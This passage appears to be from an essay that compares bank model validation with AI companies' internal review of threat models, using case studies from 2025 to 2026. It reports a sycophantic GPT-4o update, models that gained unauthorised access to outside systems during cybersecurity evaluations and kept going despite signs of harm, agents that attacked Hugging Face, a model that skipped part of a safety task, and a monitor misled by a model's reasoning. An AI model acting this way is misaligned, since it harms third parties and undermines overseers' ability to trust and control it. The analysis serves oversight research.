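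Schuett notes that many AI risks are unprecedented, so developers have to rely on forecasts. Even tests become less reliable if a model can tell it is being tested and behaves differently. A validator at a bank can sometimes win an argument by pointing to last year's losses, but the reviewer of a threat model usually has only reasoning and indirect evidence. An executive can always reply that the feared event has never happened, so the reviewer's standing matters more than it does at a bank.

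The difference is partly one of degree, since banks also have to prepare for rare crises. The 2011 guidance states that some models are hard to validate because data are scarce, and it recommends paying more attention to their limitations and disclosing them fully to senior management. For long-range forecasting models, it suggests watching for early signs of error while the real evidence accumulates.

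AI developers could do something similar by checking the steps of a threat model separately. They cannot wait for a biological attack, but they can test whether amateurs struggle with the harmless laboratory tasks that the drafters assumed were difficult. If most succeed, the obstacle is weaker than the drafters thought. Such a test can correct a step already in the threat model, but it is unlikely to reveal an entirely different route to harm.

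Another method is to compare a model with an independent alternative. Two AI companies could exchange threat models and investigate the differences, but agreement would be weaker evidence that the models are right than it seemed, especially if both companies had consulted the same experts. The 2011 guidance warns banks not to take too much comfort from a close match.

Caution does not make up for a flawed model either. A bank that plans for an extreme loss may still be unprotected if its model misjudges the range of possible losses. Similarly, a very strict threshold for helping amateurs may do little to stop a trained virologist.

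Banks also have a financial reason to want accurate models. In their 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC reasoned that the bank as a whole bears the risk of a bad model, so its directors have reason to listen to a validator even when a profitable department objects. Investors can punish AI companies for visible mistakes too. Schuett notes that Google's parent lost $100 billion in market value after its Bard chatbot made errors in a public demo. But most victims of an AI-assisted pandemic would have no connection to the company, and their losses would always far exceed the company's. Directors who thought only about the company's finances would therefore spend too little on finding gaps in its threat models.

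## Cases that tested internal review

Several episodes at OpenAI and Anthropic between April 2025 and September 2026 show what happened to some reviewers' doubts. They aren't a representative sample, because outsiders learned of them only when a company chose to publish something, users noticed a problem, or somebody talked to a journalist. A reviewer who corrects a threat model before anyone builds the tests may leave nothing to report, and one who is right but ignored stays unnoticed until something goes wrong. The cases therefore can't show how often internal review works, or that Anthropic makes more mistakes than companies that publish less.

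Some failures began with a threat model that omitted or misjudged a danger. In others, the company had identified the danger correctly but didn't implement the protection it had planned. A specialist reading a draft threat model may notice a missing attacker, but won't discover that someone left a filter switched off.

### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the rollout. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, is the main account of what went wrong.

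Before each launch, experienced model designers at OpenAI spend time talking to the new model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them reported that an update to GPT-4o "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it, and the testers did not identify it as the problem. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The other tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' concerns, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

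The measurements were weaker evidence than they seemed, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and used the same kind of ratings to judge it in trials with real users. A model that has learned to please people should do well on such a test. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, as saying the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it incorporated this feedback.

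A hypothetical example shows how informative a vague doubt can be. Suppose 5 out of every 100 updates have a serious flaw, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of flawed updates and 20% of sound ones. They would then be uneasy about 4 flawed updates and 19 sound ones, so an update that made them uneasy would have a 4 in 23 chance of being seriously flawed, or about 17%, up from 5%. If flawed updates do as well in user trials as sound ones, a good trial result would not lower that risk. An executive might accept it for a change that is easy to reverse, and OpenAI needed only about a day to restore the old version of GPT-4o. The same risk would be much harder to accept when publishing a model's weights, because the company could not take them back.

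Sycophancy does not belong to any of the three categories that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks most closely, so the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) had no threat model to approve. But the safety tests that could block a launch still rested on an assumption about who would cause harm, because they mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users. The update put users who meant no harm at risk, including some who relied on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that OpenAI admitted had not been a primary focus.

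OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as a reason to block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the user trials look good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy. In its account, OpenAI did not say who decided to launch, how many testers had doubts, or whether any of them had asked for a delay. The best evidence that the new rule works would be a launch stopped because testers felt uneasy, but outsiders might never hear of one.

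### A "very low" rating based on 16 people

In its first Risk Report (February 2026), Anthropic rated the risk from automated research and development as "very low". Most of its tests of whether a model could work independently had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed this part of the report and agreed with the rating, but did not think Anthropic had presented enough evidence for it. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating on that evidence alone. Its own tests of the model reassured it, as did the lack of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any of the relevant fields during months of public use.

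Anthropic had reported that none of the 16 respondents thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, but five had initially given a different answer. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that person as a no. The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer.

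METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), an updated version of the same review, includes a more basic objection to the questionnaire. The most reassuring answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 45%. All 15 could have put the chance at 45%, which would be a poor basis for calling the risk very low. METR suggested adding an option such as "less than 1%", or letting people enter any percentage.

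METR also noticed that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think that the company had put strong pressure on them, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, rechecking only the alarming answers biases the result toward lower risk, because nobody contacts an employee who misread the question and gave a reassuring answer. The wording may have added to this bias, since the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

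METR disputed the threat model as well as the evidence. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research. METR replied that AI progress could speed up enormously before research was fully automated. For example, AI models might do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the overall direction. Every employee could then correctly answer no to the survey question despite the danger. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it, because a model could in principle become dangerous in biology or hacking first.

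Anthropic's reply, as far as METR described it, was narrow. METR expected the company to correct the count and clarify that the survey question had assumed only "modest" improvements to the tools around the model, so METR dropped two objections from the updated review. Neither correction addressed the threat model or the 50% problem.

The August report went further, whether or not METR was the reason. Anthropic estimated how much AI was already speeding up its research, and looked separately at fields such as robotics, biotechnology and weapons development. Some of this evidence was thin, since thezvi notes that the robotics estimate came from one interviewee. Anthropic also introduced a test based on problems its staff had already solved, which is a better way to track progress than asking people to predict it. Model 2, an unreleased internal model, diagnosed 62.8% of the problems, below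 the 85% that Anthropic thought would indicate a substitute for its research staff.

Anthropic had published its internal review of the October 2025 pilot report alongside the work of Bowman and colleagues. Its reviewers also assessed the February report, but the company shared that review privately with METR, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone inside the company noticed the miscounted answer or the missing danger. If the reviewers raised these problems and the executives approved the report anyway, the reviewers lacked influence. If they didn't notice the problems, the company needs more thorough reviewers, or ones who think less like the drafters.

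METR's review also came late. METR began it on 6 March and sent Anthropic the final versions on 27 April. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review's conclusions did not cover. Anthropic let METR publish without redactions, but it had the right to veto publication, so a more damaging review might never have appeared. METR hopes to limit the company's control to redactions in future.

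### Eleven months without the filters

In its February report, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". One of the main protections was classifiers that block dangerous requests. In August the company disclosed that these classifiers had never covered the platforms where outside contractors talk to its models and give feedback. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people had access. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logs that might have revealed the problem.

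Anthropic had correctly identified the danger, an attacker with limited resources who gets help from a model, and had built a suitable protection. It failed mainly in execution, but its analysis had also left out one way for an attacker to reach a model. The company acknowledged that in February it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". An attacker with limited resources could probably have got a job with one of its vendors. A reviewer might have exposed the gap in February by asking for a list of everyone who could use a model without the classifiers.

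When Anthropic searched the old conversations, an AI model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Most came from the company's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the 62 that did not, plus 30 chosen at random from the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company was more worried that it might have other gaps of the same kind. It retroactively changed its February rating to "low".

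The Next Web does not explain how Anthropic found the gap. More is known about how other failures in the August report came to light, from that article and from thezvi's long extracts:

| Failure | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| Contractors used models outside their assigned work | An outside tip in April 2026 |
| Training exposed models' written reasoning to grading | Further analysis, after staff thought they had fixed almost every source |
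| A bug trained a model to misbehave when it should only have learned to report misbehaviour | Staff noticed and restarted training from an earlier point |
| An employee's unmonitored agents had access to sensitive computing resources | One accidentally deleted other people's jobs |
| Several models trained on transcripts that staff had meant to exclude | Staff were investigating a recent model's behaviour, between 15 July and publication in August |
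| Claude avoided part of a safety research task | A manual check three days later |
| Models had internet access during cybersecurity evaluations | A search of old records, prompted by events at OpenAI |

Neither account credits any of these discoveries to the formal review of a Risk Report. Staff found several through ordinary work, an agent's clumsiness exposed one, and two depended on someone outside the company. Most of the problems were failures to carry out a sensible plan. For instance, poisoned training data was already on Anthropic's list of routes to catastrophe, and the company had filters to exclude the unwanted transcripts, but someone had misconfigured them and nobody noticed for several generations of models. Reading the threat model would not have revealed this, but an auditor could have caught it by adding a marked transcript and checking whether the filters removed it.

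Anthropic estimated that it had exposed the model's reasoning in 5.1% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and in 2.7% for two later models. This case is more discouraging because METR's questions about the pilot report had already uncovered a related problem in 2025. The 2025 reviewers improved the written assessment, but a similar weakness returned through another part of the training process.

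### The disputed misalignment rating

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It said its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating, but it chose the higher one because it was less certain. The decision was cautious but slightly odd, because a company that has become less certain of its conclusion should presumably say which argument it trusts less.

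The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve these reports. Senior people argued on both sides of the change, according to The Next Web, but outsiders do not know who they were or whether Anthropic's stress-testing team had recommended the change. The argument is public only because Anthropic published an unusual internal review, which it had asked one of its own models to write.

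Anthropic gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The model took 24 minutes. Its review was largely favourable but included three criticisms:

- One section was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, on which Anthropic relied, had repeatedly failed, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data.
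- Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about the models' alignment, when it could have published a less detailed version.

Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail. It published the report without doing so. Its policy allows at most six months between reports, so it had to publish by August, but the text was still more reassuring than the company itself thought justified.

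A reviewer that can read thousands of internal documents in minutes is useful for finding claims that contradict the record. But a Claude model's review is weak independent evidence about whether Claude models are misaligned. Anthropic would most need a reliable review if Mythos 5 had dangerous goals and could hide them, but that is also when Mythos 5's own review would be least reliable. Anthropic need not publish staff objections, so readers may also learn more about an AI model's objections than about the staff's.

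Thezvi's main complaint is about Anthropic's threat model. In February, the model included harm from AI models that "make more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". By August, according to thezvi, the company had excluded honest mistakes and careless code and was concentrating on intentional harm. The narrower definition makes the argument easier to follow, but it leaves out a danger the company had thought worth including in February. A record of any employee who objected to the change would be very useful to the next reviewers.

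Thezvi also rejects Anthropic's claim that its threat modelling is sufficient. The August report lists eight routes to catastrophe and explains why each is unlikely. Anthropic treats this as evidence about routes it has not listed, but it chose the eight routes and then worked on defences against them, so they may be unlikely only because Anthropic prepared for them.

### Harm during the tests themselves

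Events at both companies in 2026 showed that something can go badly wrong before evaluations have established whether a model is dangerous.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning suggested they thought the targets were simulated.

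Anthropic (2026) later withdrew that explanation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been willing to cause harm to finish the task. In experiments with the most serious case, which involved Mythos 5, researchers made it clearer that the environment was real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often but generally went ahead, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

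Anthropic now thinks the misconfigured network and the models' own behavior both contributed to the incidents, so a reviewer should ask for changes to the threat models as well as the network. Proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but the models should have behaved better without it. The company's pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested the models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted area.

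Anthropic has since built such a test, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The company is unsure how concerning the 30% figure is, because it doesn't know how well the simulation predicts real-world behaviour. It also found that one kind of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. The monitor would have repeated the model's mistake, so a reviewer who counted it as a separate safeguard would have overestimated the protection it gave.

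Anthropic blamed its first explanation partly on its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. The search behind that disclosure had also missed a set of transcripts with internet access. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR, and identified a fourth incident, from January. As with the pilot report, an outside review helped the company find something its staff had missed. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found no other incidents of similar severity. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents for at least eight weeks, and Anthropic's employees are allowed to share confidential information with it. METR could ask them whether anyone inside the company had challenged the July explanation before it was published.

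OpenAI had a larger incident in July 2026, when agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that roughly 700 of about 1,200 agents had taken part, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation would score them.

OpenAI's threat models partly covered this, since the one for cyberattacks already included a model that bypasses its containment. The weakness was more in the timing of the review. The SAG normally receives a report after staff have run the evaluations, which works well if the danger comes from releasing the model but gives the SAG no regular chance to ask whether the evaluation itself could hurt someone.

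Thezvi adds that most of the harm at OpenAI was incidental, including accidental corruption of the company's training process. If that is right, a threat model limited to AI systems that deliberately cause catastrophe would have missed much of it. The same criticism applies to the narrower definition that Anthropic published a month after the attack.

OpenAI's later changes, such as pausing by default after a security alert and reviewing safety before employees use a model, mostly moved review earlier. This addresses the timing gap better than another pre-release test would. But the changes leave open who should review the design of a dangerous evaluation before it starts, and the July agents were at the earliest stage, when they were supposed to be in a sandbox.

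To judge OpenAI's internal review, it would be most useful to know whether anyone warned before July that an evaluation could harm a third party. If someone gave a written warning and nobody acted on it, that would suggest the reviewers had too little influence. If nobody had thought of the risk, OpenAI would need different reviewers, such as security staff from companies its agents might reach.

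### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Unlike in the GPT-4o case, OpenAI had measured the behaviour that worried it, and the result counted against the launch. Like the July attack, the finding raised concern about what a model does during its work.

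Executives who had just dealt with the Hugging Face attack may not have needed persuading to stop the release. The decision formally belonged to the chief executive or a designee, and the SAG's advice is unknown. If the executives stopped the release against the SAG's advice, the company would have reason to worry about its reviewers. If the SAG objected first and the executives agreed, this would be the clearest case so far of the advisory process working as intended.
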